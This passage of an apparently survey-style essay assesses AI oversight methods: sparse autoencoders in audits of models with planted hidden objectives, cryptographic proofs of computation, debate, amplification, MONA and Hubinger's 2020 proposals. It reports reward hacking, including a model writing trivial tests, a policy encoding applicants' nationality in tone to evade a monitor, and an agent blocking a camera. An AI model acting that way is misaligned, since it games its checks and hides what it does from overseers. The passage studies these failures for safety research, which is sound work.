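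*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post on the same work, says that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. The researchers had wanted SAEs to win and were "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. Earlier successes were real but narrow. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* mentions removing bias from a classifier and stopping a model from writing a certain type of code, but notes that each study examined one example and that some used weaker baselines than others.

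Other groups reported disappointing results from using SAEs to steer models and to make them forget dangerous knowledge. Given all these results, Smith and colleagues decided to put less effort into improving SAEs for now. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat the alternatives. They kept SAEs as a tool for investigating strange behaviour, and said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main flaws.

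### Looking for the unexpected

A linear probe can only detect a concept its designer has thought of. *Position* (2025) argues that the negative results for SAEs come from tasks where researchers already know the concept they want, whereas SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody has specified. For instance, an auditor could use them to find an unexpected reason for a biased decision.

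This is a good reply to the DeepMind experiment, and it suits an overseer's needs because the most worrying behaviour may be something nobody thought to train a probe for. But discovery depends on the dictionary being reasonably complete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in a synthetic test. Features may be easier or harder to recover in real models, but nobody can check this in the same way because the true features aren't known.

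Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would get its own feature only in a dictionary with about a billion live features. A model could still express a rare concept through a combination of common features, so the information might be present but hard to find. An auditor who finds no feature for a dangerous plan has therefore learned very little about whether the model has such a plan. Finding the feature would be more informative, but the auditor would still have to establish what the model uses it for.

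### SAEs in model audits

By 2025 researchers were using SAEs to investigate misbehaviour in large models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) studies models that start to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow kind of bad example. The researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o, then applied it to conversations with later versions. They attribute the broad misbehaviour to features that represent personas, or types of character. Nobody had to specify a persona in advance, so this is the exploratory use that SAEs' defenders have in mind.

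Another way to test SAEs is to give a model a hidden objective and see whether auditors can find it. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes such audits, in which auditors can combine SAEs with behavioural tests and analysis of the training data. The experimenters know the hidden objective, so they can count successes and failures. But when auditors use several tools, a success does not show how much the SAE contributed.

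*AuditBench* (2026) makes this easier to study by giving an AI agent a separate SAE tool for investigating models with planted behaviours. The tool runs the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 50 prompts and collects the 50 most active features at each token. That is far too many to read, so a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removes features that concern only grammar or formatting. It also discards tokens whose active features don't form a coherent group. Some filtering is unavoidable with large dictionaries, but it could remove the one odd feature that would have revealed the hidden behaviour.

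The feature atlases address a related weakness, which is that a list of features can look complete when it isn't. They describe a new model using features found across a panel of reference models and report separately whatever doesn't fit. An auditor can then see that the description is missing something, even without knowing what, but still has to work out whether the unexplained part is dangerous.

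### What the scaling curves predicted

In mid-2024, a forecaster could have seen that carefully tuned SAEs of several sizes showed a smooth improvement in reconstruction. Few oversight proposals have had such orderly evidence, but it did not meet the strict definition of the scaling signal, which requires a growing lead over the baseline. The baseline for detecting a known danger is a linear probe, and no one had plotted the SAE's lead over a probe against dictionary size.

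The curves correctly predicted that larger dictionaries would reconstruct activations more accurately. To predict better oversight as well, a forecaster would have needed separate evidence that oversight improves with reconstruction. For example, a series of SAEs might have shown that as reconstruction error fell, they got better at detecting unfamiliar harmful prompts and increased their lead over probes. The DeepMind experiment doesn't rule out such a trend at larger sizes, but it gives no reason to expect one.

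The other signals were weaker. An SAE costs a lot to train and little to use, but nobody had published figures showing that the cost of dictionaries of the same quality was falling. In its forecast about engineering, Anthropic named an obstacle but set out no steps or tests. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues were more cautious, noting that researchers had no agreed measure of their real goal and that some of the remaining problems needed new research, not just more computing.

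In late 2026, SAEs are at level 1 because they run on production models and help people investigate those models. They have not reached level 2, because SAEs don't themselves judge or reward a model's behaviour, and nobody has shown that a policy trained with their help does better than one trained with a simpler monitor. Audits with planted behaviours can show whether SAEs find a known problem, but level 3 would require a case in which an SAE finding led to a change in a model that people then used.

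## Checking an untrusted computer's work: a completed case from cryptography

Most of the AI methods covered so far are less than ten years old, too new to show how an oversight idea matures over decades. Cryptography has an older example. Since the 1980s, theorists have studied how a weak computer, the verifier, can check the work of a powerful one, the prover, without trusting it. Debate draws on this theory. For more than twenty years nobody could run the resulting protocols on useful problems, but companies now sell software based on them.

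In 1991, László Babai and three colleagues imagined one reliable PC monitoring "a herd of supercomputers" with untested hardware and unreliable software. Walfish and Blumberg's 2015 survey, *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, describes how researchers began to make this practical.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sum-check protocol dates from around 1990 and lets a verifier check a very long sum with little work. Suppose the prover claims that 3, 5, 4 and 9 add up to 21. The formula $g(x,y) = 3 + x + 2y + 3xy$ gives these four numbers when $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts.

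1. The prover adds $g(x,0)$ and $g(x,1)$ and sends the result, $8 + 5x$. The verifier checks that its values at $x=0$ and $x=1$, which are 8 and 13, add up to 21.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and puts it in place of $x$. The prover's formula gives 58, so the prover now has to show that $g(10,0) + g(10,1) = 58$.
3. The prover sends a formula for $g(10,y)$, which is $13 + 32y$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 13 and 45, which add up to 58.
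4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, for $y$. The prover's formula gives 237, or 35 modulo 101. The verifier works out $g(10,7)$ itself, also gets 35, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 22. The honest formula would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a false one, such as $8 + 6x$. At $x = 10$ this gives 68 instead of 58, which leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. The lie survives a round only if the verifier happens to pick a number at which the true and false formulas agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the chance is at most 1 in 101 per round, or about 2% over both rounds. In general:

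$$P(\text{verifier accepts a false sum}) \le \frac{n \cdot d}{|F|}$$

Here $n$ is the number of rounds, $d$ is the highest power of any variable in $g$, and $|F|$ is how many numbers the verifier can choose from. Each extra round doubles the number of terms the protocol can handle, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. For that sum, if $d$ is 2 and $|F|$ is $2^{128}$, the chance of accepting a false result is about 2 in $10^{37}$.

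Every entry in a matrix product is a sum of this kind, and most of the work in a neural network is matrix products. The verifier still needs the value of $g$ at one random point, which may depend on a huge amount of data. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), practical systems solve this by having the prover commit to the data in advance with a short cryptographic fingerprint. The prover can then reveal the value at that point but can't change the data.

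### From theorems to working systems

Theorists introduced interactive proofs in 1985. By the early 1990s they had proved that a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same large class that appears in the theory of debate. They had also proved the PCP theorem, which, with later refinements, implies that a verifier can check a specially encoded proof by reading only three randomly chosen bits.

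These results were useless in practice. The early interactive protocols took the prover exponential time. Walfish and Blumberg write that proofs based on the PCP theorem would have taken thousands of years to generate and check, and would have needed more bits of storage than there are atoms in the universe.

Two papers changed this. In 2007 Ishai, Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky showed how a prover could commit to an encoded proof without writing it all out. In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published an interactive protocol that, for certain kinds of computation, required only polynomial work from the prover. Researchers built working systems on both ideas in 2012 and 2013.

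Walfish and Blumberg compared these systems on multiplying two 128-by-128 matrices. A computer could do this in 3.5 milliseconds with ordinary arithmetic or 103 milliseconds with full precision. Checking a proof took between 10 and 36 milliseconds, so it saved time only if the user needed full precision. Most of the systems also required setup work. With Zaatar and Pinocchio, two of the better general-purpose systems, the verifier had to check thousands of multiplications before it saved time overall. The prover usually did several orders of magnitude more work than the multiplication required.

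Walfish and Blumberg called the systems "basically toys" and wrote that none was practical enough to attract venture capital. They still expected, correctly, that real applications would appear within a few years. But they considered large cloud computing jobs the natural use and mentioned anonymous versions of Bitcoin only as a "speculative application". Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses such proofs to keep transactions private, launched in 2016.

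### What a proof costs now

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Each computer repeats every computation in each new block of transactions. They could instead check a proof that the results are correct. Developers have therefore built zkVMs, programs that can run ordinary software and prove that it ran correctly.

In *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs*, published by the investment firm a16z crypto, the computer scientist Justin Thaler estimated that proving a computation takes close to a million times as much work as running it. A later a16z crypto post, *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs*, gives a figure of roughly 10,000 times for the firm's own zkVM, Jolt, compared with millions four years earlier. The firm measured its own product, so the newer figure needs independent confirmation.

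Proving Ethereum's blocks as fast as they appear, one every 12 seconds, has become a common test. In a May 2025 test of SP1 Hypercube, 200 graphics cards (GPUs) kept up with 93% of blocks, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reports that a later version needed only 16 newer cards for 99.7% of blocks. By July 2026, a competing system, OpenVM, needed four cards and averaged 5 seconds per block, according to Sun (2026), *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*. By comparison, running a block directly takes less than a tenth of a second on average, according to *A native zkEVM scales bandwidth, not just execution*.

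These are the developers' own figures, and the proofs may not all be equally secure. The Ethereum Foundation reported in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) that costs had fallen 45-fold, but also that many systems relied on mathematical conjectures, some of which researchers had since disproved. A system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80, which would make it about a million times easier to attack. Some of the apparent savings may therefore have come from weaker proofs. Auditors have also found bugs in Jolt and OpenVM, according to zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast*.

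Ethereum doesn't yet depend on these proofs. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) described a trial on a test network whose computers still ran the transactions themselves. Some rollups, which are commercial services that process transactions outside the main chain, already use proofs, but they compete with cheaper rollups that accept a result unless somebody challenges it. BlockEden.xyz's *Cysic Venus Open-Sources the ZK Proving Stack Making Ethereum Real-Time Verification Economical* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the cheaper kind holds over $40 billion and the leading proof-based ones about $3.3 billion, and attributes the difference to the cost of proofs.

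A proof can show that a particular neural network produced a particular output. Xia and colleagues found that proving one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model took 249 to 341 times as long as running it on the same GPU. For a fine-tuning step, the ratio was 5,000 to 11,000. These ratios aren't comparable with those for zkVMs, which use a different baseline. For the whole Llama model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The paper also proposes a method that takes milliseconds but has a weaker cryptographic guarantee.

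### What brought the cost down

Better protocols account for nearly all of the improvement up to 2013. Walfish and Blumberg write that trillion-fold speedups over naive versions of the protocols were not unusual, thanks to better theory and careful engineering. For comparison, computers that doubled in speed every two years from 1992 to 2013 would have become only about 1,400 times faster.

Hardware has mattered more since then. On the same MacBook, Jolt went from about 1 million to 2 million steps per second when its developers replaced the underlying cryptography, and to 10 million when they also used the laptop's GPU. Thaler estimates that GPUs and hand-built components for common operations can together make a zkVM 50 times faster. Software still helps. OpenVM halved the number of GPUs it needed within three weeks, mostly by changing how it runs the program before proving it.

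Speeding up one part of the process often achieves little overall. Xia and colleagues cite a system that ran the sum-check step eight times faster but produced whole proofs only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, because other steps then took most of the time.

None of these sources measures how much paying customers contributed. Customers fund the work and influence what engineers optimise, though they don't themselves make a protocol more efficient. Of the 20 hardware designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tested on neural networks.

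Blockchains also made a very high overhead affordable. Thaler notes that an Ethereum node does only about $25 worth of computing a year, so proving all of it could cost less than $1 million even with a huge overhead. That may be worth paying for a network that holds hundreds of billions of dollars. Because the computation was small and mistakes were expensive, proofs became usable on blockchains long before they were cheap enough for ordinary cloud computing.

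### The four signals in 1992, 2008 and 2013

| Signal | 1992 | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale results that improve with scale | Unknown, as nobody had a working system | Unknown | Partly present: theory predicted a growing advantage on larger matrices, but tests were small |
| A falling cost curve | No measured prices | No measured prices, but much lower costs in theory | Nearly present: costs fell quickly, though the systems handled different kinds of program |
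| A prerequisite capability on trend | Absent: computers were improving, but far too slowly to run the protocols | Absent: nobody had named the computing power needed or a year | Absent: prototypes were still orders of magnitude too slow, with no date for closing the gap |
| A written path to implementation | Absent | Absent | Absent: researchers listed open problems but no ordered steps with tests |

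In 1992 an observer could point to faster computers every year, an obvious use, and a mathematical proof that a weak verifier could check the work. All three remained true for two decades, but no usable system appeared. The theorems showed that checking could take little computation, but the prover still needed an infeasible amount.

The theoretical advances of 2007 and 2008 were a better sign, since working systems followed within five years. They supplied the missing idea and left a problem of efficiency, which engineers could work on. Few people recognised this at the time. Walfish and Blumberg recall that researchers still thought implementations were out of the question.

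Another theoretical breakthrough also failed to produce a practical method. In 2009 Craig Gentry found a way to compute on encrypted data, and within a year this led to new protocols for checking outsourced work. The protocols looked exciting, but Walfish and Blumberg left them out of their 2015 survey because they still seemed to require too much computation. An observer therefore could not have predicted which approach would succeed from a theoretical breakthrough alone.

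The most useful signal was the amount of computation these systems needed, as measured in 2012 and 2013. Several groups had running systems, and each new one needed less computation or handled more kinds of program than earlier ones. Zcash launched in 2016. An observer who waited for these measurements would have had much less warning than one who followed the theory, but a better reason to expect success.

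The written path came last. Thaler's post set out stages with numerical targets for speed and memory, and security stages that require formally verified proofs that the protocol and the software are correct. In December 2025 the Ethereum Foundation set dated security targets for 2026. By then cryptographic proofs had been in commercial use for about nine years. Someone who required a written path before taking the idea seriously would have missed its development.

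### Why AI oversight is harder

Cryptographic proofs depend on an exact definition of correctness. The verifier needs to know the program, the input and the claimed output, or at least short fingerprints of large inputs. No comparable definition exists for whether a research plan is wise or a novel is good. A proof could show that an AI judge gave an answer 9 out of 10, but not that the answer deserved that score. Such a proof would not have caught the fake refusals that fooled the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

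Even a proof that the right program ran can mislead people. Xia and colleagues describe how a company could claim to run a large model but choose its weights so that it behaves like a much smaller one, and the proof would still be valid. Similarly, Thaler points out that proving ordinary software ran correctly is of limited value if the software is flawed.

The exact definition also made progress easier because theorists could work out on paper what resources a protocol needed and how likely it was to err. They could therefore tell when a new protocol was better, even during the decades when nobody could run the protocols. Debate researchers can prove theorems about idealised judges, but they need experiments to learn how real ones behave. A verifier's chance of error can be made as small as needed by drawing random numbers from a larger range, whereas adding similar judges to a debate may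 not reduce errors.

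## When a partial version counts, and a list of 2020 checked in 2026

Nobody disputes that cryptographic proofs of computation came into use. It is harder to say whether an AI oversight method has, because researchers usually build only a partial version that drops some parts of the proposal. People may say the proposal was right if this version works, and they can blame the missing parts if it fails.

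Anyone measuring how useful a readiness signal is first has to sort past proposals into successes and failures. A lenient person and a strict one can sort the same proposals very differently, depending on whether they count partial versions as successes.

### Two tests

The first test is whether the partial version keeps the component that the proposal's safety argument depends on. In debate, that component is an opponent who earns reward by exposing lies. In amplification, it is the person who decides how to split a question and combine the answers. A version without this component may be useful, but its success is weak evidence that the original idea was safe.

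The second test is whether people would have counted the version's failure against the proposal. This follows from a rule of probability. If $H$ means that the proposal is sound, $S$ that the experiment succeeds and $F$ that it fails, then:

$$P(H) = P(S)\,P(H \mid S) + P(F)\,P(H \mid F)$$

Confidence before an experiment must equal the average of the possible confidence levels afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose someone gives a proposal a 30% chance of being sound and the experiment an even chance of success. If success would raise the 30% to 45%, failure must lower it to 15%. Someone who would stay at 30% after a failure because they thought the experiment was too crude must also stay at 30% after a success.

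This test is hard to apply honestly once the result is known. The best guide is how researchers treated earlier failures of similar versions.

### One criticism without a rebuttal

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues call their 2026 training run debate, although in its main form Alice could not reply to Bob's criticism. With only two statements, the formula behind the 2018 proposal shrinks to:

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\; H(q, x_0, x_1) = 1$$

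With a single criticism, a fast judge can settle only problems in the class $\Sigma_2^P$, even if the players are perfect. Computer scientists believe that this class is much smaller than PSPACE, which debate reaches when the number of turns can grow. With cross-examination, debate reaches NEXP, which is at least as large as PSPACE. Limiting debate to one criticism therefore loses most of the theoretical claim that a weak judge can settle very hard questions.

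The run does keep the opponent, though, since Bob earned reward only when Alice lost. It therefore passes the first test for the argument about incentives but not for the argument about hard questions.

The second test gives a less clear result, but it seems fair to count the run as a success for a short form of debate. Short debates between people failed to help judges in 2022, and Michael and colleagues later attributed this partly to the debates being short. By that reasoning, a success with one criticism should also be weak evidence. But the DeepMind researchers had a capable model, a clear baseline and strong reasons to want debate to work, so a failure would have been hard to dismiss.

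The reader who disputed Elasky and colleagues' use of the word had a stronger case, because a critic that picks its own side and is never trained to win lacks the component that was supposed to make lying a losing strategy.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* sometimes uses the name even more loosely. It describes debate in one place as agents competing in front of a human judge, but elsewhere as a method that uses "agent self-critique". It also gives "LLM debate" as an example of agents collaborating as peers. A model that criticises its own answer has no opponent to beat, and collaborating agents may have no reason to expose each other's errors.

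### Debaters that never trained

In 2024, Khan and colleagues and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues both used the name "debate" for experiments in which they did not train the debaters through the debate game. *Black-box make-AI-solve-it*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, groups prover-estimator debate and the debate safety case with several other papers with "debate" in their titles. A count of successes from such a list would combine a protocol, a plan and a set of experiments.

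Inference-time debate fails the first test. The safety argument applies to debaters trained towards their best strategies, and Buhl and colleagues list this among their plan's assumptions. Without training, honesty may win only because the models already tend to be honest or are bad at lying.

It does poorly on the second test too. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues got mixed results when the judge could see all the material, and Google DeepMind went on to train debaters anyway. That was reasonable, since the debaters in the study had not been trained under the incentives that the theory describes. For the same reason, the positive results with untrained debaters aren't strong evidence for the theory. They show only that judges can learn from arguments of this kind, and debate could hardly work if they couldn't.

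### Constitutional AI under older names

Constitutional AI looks a little like recursive reward modeling, because a model helps to evaluate another model's answers and its verdicts train a reward model. Loose descriptions of the older proposal make the two look more alike. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes recursive reward modeling as a hierarchy of reward models "ultimately grounded in human judgement", and Constitutional AI could pass for a one-level hierarchy grounded in principles that people wrote. But the survey treats Constitutional AI, like training on human preferences, as a way to specify values, and discusses recursive reward modeling alongside debate as a way to extend oversight.

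The first test supports treating recursive reward modeling and Constitutional AI as separate methods. Recursive reward modeling keeps a person as the judge, but Constitutional AI removes the person from the comparisons about harm. Constitutional AI also has no second round in which the trained model helps people oversee a stronger one.

It could be called amplification because, in its first stage, the model learns to give its revised answers straight away. But no person decides how to divide the question, and the model usually doesn't divide it at all.

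If Constitutional AI had failed in 2022, few people would have concluded that either of the older ideas was wrong. They would more likely have blamed a weak model or badly worded principles. Constitutional AI clearly succeeded as its own method, and there is little reason to credit that success to another proposal.

### Reasoning models as amplification

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcing the attempts that reach a correct answer. Later versions then do better with the same amount of reasoning, or a smaller model learns to imitate the successful attempts. This resembles the cycle in amplification, where a slow process produces answers that a model learns to give quickly.

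The original literature gives the comparison some support, since Christiano and colleagues likened amplification to the way AlphaZero learns from its own search. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* notes that the model can play the person's role "some fixed fraction of the time", and if that fraction rises to 100%, the model consults only itself.

That last step removes the safety argument. Hubinger explains that the ideal version of amplification consists entirely of people, so any drive towards a goal should come from people whose behaviour the system's designers can control. Training a reasoning model on problems with known answers reinforces any chain of thought that reaches the correct answer, including ones that no person would have approved. Jain and colleagues evidently don't accept the comparison, since they still count amplification as untested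 on realistic tasks.

Under the second test, the two do have something in common. Amplification assumes that a model gives better answers when it works at length than when it answers at once, and that it can learn from those better answers. If reasoning models had failed to improve in this way, their failure would have counted against amplification. Their success therefore supports this assumption, but not the claim that the result stays faithful to human judgement.

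### A method that runs but has little reason to spread

The opposite problem arises when a method is complete and works, but developers have no reason to use it. One example is Google DeepMind's Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It was designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where no single step would earn the reward by itself.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for the rewards that come later. A policy can therefore learn to use its first step to make cheating possible on its second. Ordinary training chooses each action to maximise:

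$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards matter. MONA drops the sum over later steps and maximises:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later without seeing what happens. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

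Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings, using the same supervision for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which its own code could easily pass. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on hidden tests. With MONA, its reward was lower but its programs were better.

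In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant as having a very low ratio of debt to income, and an English applicant with identical finances as having very little disposable income. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

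The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, analysed results that the DeepMind team had released for a neural network policy. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time, and the MONA agent never did. Heath's analysis confirms the published numbers but isn't an independent run of the experiment.

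### What MONA costs

MONA depends on the overseer not learning from outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a frozen copy of the model would finish the loan task, the cheating came back. The policy encoded the nationality in the tone of its summary, and the frozen model responded to it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers.

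MONA limits good surprises as well as bad ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems because they consider the risks too limited to justify this loss. They make an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare, disguised violations of some safety property and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

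Building a good source of approval is another open problem. The perfect score in the grid experiment came from approval based on a known good policy, which a real overseer wouldn't have. Heath replaced it with two small models that had learned to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the agent with perfect approval. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Agents that can barely push a box have had little chance to learn to cheat, so the result leaves open whether learned approval is safe.

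MONA is at level 2 because, in small artificial tasks, it did better than ordinary training at what the researchers actually wanted. Reaching level 3 now depends less on any missing capability than on whether a developer will accept weaker performance in exchange for protection against a danger it may not see. Constitutional AI was easier to adopt in products because it reduced the need for human labels. The four readiness signals track whether a method can work, but they don't measure whether anyone will want it enough to accept its drawbacks.

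### Eleven proposals from 2020

The two tests help with individual claims, but estimating how often proposals succeed requires a list drawn up in advance. Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published one in May 2020. He asked four questions about each proposal: whether people would want a model to pursue its training objective, whether training would produce a model that pursued it, whether a leading developer could afford the training, and whether the finished system would be good enough for the jobs people wanted done.

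Each proposal combines a way of training a model with a way of checking that it isn't deceptive or otherwise dangerous. Many of the checks use transparency tools, which show people what a network is computing. Others use relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic and training lowers that estimate.

In the microscope AI proposal, people train a model only to predict, then study what it has learned and make the decisions themselves. In STEM AI, developers train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, hoping it never learns enough about people to trick them. In the last proposal on the list, developers use reinforcement learning to train an agent along with a second model that explains the agent to people, then discard the agent and use only the second model.

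Under the strict grades below, a system counts only if it includes every part of the proposal. Under the lenient grades, it counts if it resembles the main training method, or the main tool if the proposal is built around one. Both sets of grades are judgements, and the lenient ones are meant to include claims that fail the two tests.

| Proposal | What it needed, as stated in 2020 | Closest partial version by late 2026 | Strict level | Lenient level |
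|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | An environment where honesty and cooperation pay, and tools that a deceptive model can't fool | Audits of models with planted behaviours | Below 1 | 1 |
| Imitative amplification with regular inspections | People can split up hard tasks, and inspections catch deception as soon as it appears | Reasoning models | Below 1 | 3 |
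| Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training | The same, but with a check that the model can't learn to evade | Reasoning models that also train on AI feedback about harm | Below 1 | 3 |
| Approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training | Judging ideas is easier than having them, and the model can't game the approval | Constitutional AI, or MONA | Below 1 | 3 |
| Microscope AI | Tools that can tell prediction from goal-seeking and extract what the model knows | Sparse autoencoders on production models | Below 1 | 1 |
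| STEM AI | Strong results from scientific data alone, and tools that confirm the model considers nothing else | Protein-folding programs | Below 1 | 3 |
| Narrow reward modeling with transparency tools | A reward model that is right throughout one domain, and an agent that stops outside it | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Below 1 | 3 |
| Recursive reward modeling with relaxed adversarial training | Reward learning that works across many vaguely defined tasks | Constitutional AI | Below 1 | 3 |
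| Debate with transparency tools | Honest arguments win, and debaters can inspect each other's workings | Google DeepMind's run with a trained critic | Below 1 | 2 |
| Amplification with an added reinforcement learning goal | A task in which success goes together with good oversight | Reasoning models trained on checkable problems | Below 1 | 3 |
| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning | A model that explains an agent so well that a person can predict and match it | None that is close | Below 1 | Below 1 |

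### One list, several success rates

On the lenient reading, seven of the eleven proposals (64%) have helped to make a model that people use, but none has been run on the strict reading.

Five of the seven lenient successes depend on two disputed claims: three on calling reasoning models amplification, and two on giving Constitutional AI an older name. Without those claims, only two proposals (18%) remain at level 3. Approval-based amplification would drop to level 2 because MONA keeps its most distinctive feature, a short-sighted policy that seeks approval, but lacks the model-assisted approver that makes the proposal a form of amplification.

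STEM AI, one of the two remaining successes, is also doubtful. Biologists use protein-folding programs that aren't trained on data about people, but a program that solves one scientific problem is too limited to pose the danger that STEM AI was meant to avoid. The language models that now solve competition mathematics learned from huge amounts of human writing, so they lack the protection that STEM AI was supposed to get from keeping such material out of training.

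That leaves reinforcement learning from human feedback as a version of narrow reward modeling. It easily passes the second test, since a failure on language models would have counted heavily against learning rewards from people. It only partly passes the first, because it keeps the learned reward but has no tools for inspecting the two models and no rule that makes the agent stop in unfamiliar situations. Its users also don't limit it to one narrow domain.

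The strict score of zero is less informative than it looks, because a single missing component is enough to fail the entire list. All eleven proposals include transparency tools or relaxed adversarial training, and both need an overseer who can recognise deception inside a model, or at least confirm some simpler property that rules it out. Hubinger suggested short-sightedness as that property. MONA's training is short-sighted, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that this only removes an incentive and doesn't guarantee how the finished model behaves. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* still describes a full understanding of how agents carry out long tasks as "far beyond current capabilities", though it says researchers could identify some of the mechanisms that matter most for safety.

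The training methods overlap as well. Five of the proposals are kinds of amplification, and Hubinger describes recursive reward modeling as effectively a sixth. If these six count as one case, the list has six cases instead of eleven, and the lenient success rate falls from 64% to 50%. If they are counted separately, a forecaster could count one signal that was present for amplification in 2020 as six pieces of evidence.

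A proposal's level also depends on how the list divides up the ideas. Hubinger warned that he was describing his own versions of the proposals, which their inventors might not endorse. He added the checking tools because earlier work had mostly neglected the risk that a model learns the wrong goal. If he had listed reward modeling and debate without those tools, they would be at levels 3 and 2 today.

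## Falling costs of labels, inference and test-time compute

One of Hubinger's questions about each proposal in 2020 was whether a leading developer could afford the training. Cost is the easiest obstacle for outsiders to track, because AI companies publish their prices, which have been falling for years. But falling prices help oversight only if they are for things the method uses, and if the amount of work to oversee doesn't grow just as fast.

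An oversight method can have up to three kinds of cost. The first is wages for human labelers. The second is a per-token fee for an AI judge, usually higher for the text it writes than for the text it reads. The third is test-time compute, the extra computation a model does to reason before it answers, which can make both the judge and the policy more expensive to run.

### What a verdict costs

The cost of a human label depends mostly on how long the person needs. In the 2017 robot experiments, a comparison took three to five seconds, which would cost about a cent at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Reading one of the novels in OpenAI's summarisation project took over 12 hours, which would cost at least $87 at the same wage.

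AI agents now produce records longer than a novel. Suppose an agent leaves a record of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. At $2 per million tokens, an AI judge can read it once for $2. If the judge votes eight times, as in Google DeepMind's debate run, the eight readings cost $16. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours, which at an assumed $50 an hour costs $2,500, or about 156 times as much as the eight AI readings.

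InstructGPT's training used about 300,000 episodes. If every episode produced a record this long, running the AI judge on all of them would cost $4.8 million. Having people read them would cost $750 million and take 15 million hours, or about 7,500 people working full-time for a year. Having people read even a random 1% of the records would cost $7.5 million, more than running the AI judge on all of them.

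Kenton and colleagues call fast human judgements "hopelessly impractical" when a single attempt at a task can be millions of tokens long. They expect people to design the rules of a debate and audit the results, while models give the individual verdicts. People can also save time by judging only the doubtful cases, as the raters did in the Gemini fact-checking study.

The judge's reasoning adds little to the cost when the record is long. If the judge writes 4,000 tokens per verdict at $10 per million, eight verdicts add 32 cents to the $16. When the output being judged is short, reasoning is most of the cost, since reading a 1,000-token solution costs a fifth of a cent and 4,000 tokens of reasoning cost 4 cents. Verdicts with less reasoning are cheaper but may be bad, as with the tersest judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

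### How fast prices fall

Inference, or running a trained model, has become much cheaper, but researchers disagree widely about how much. The research organisation Epoch AI took a well-known model's score on a test and tracked the cheapest model that matched it over time. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% at 12 cents per million tokens, about 1/300 of the price.

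Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark rather than the price per token. This matters for reasoning models, which may be cheap per token but use many tokens. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index for the whole market in text and code models, using 21,024 list prices and a capability scale estimated from 64 benchmarks.

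The table converts their results to a common unit, the cost of something that was worth $100 a year earlier.

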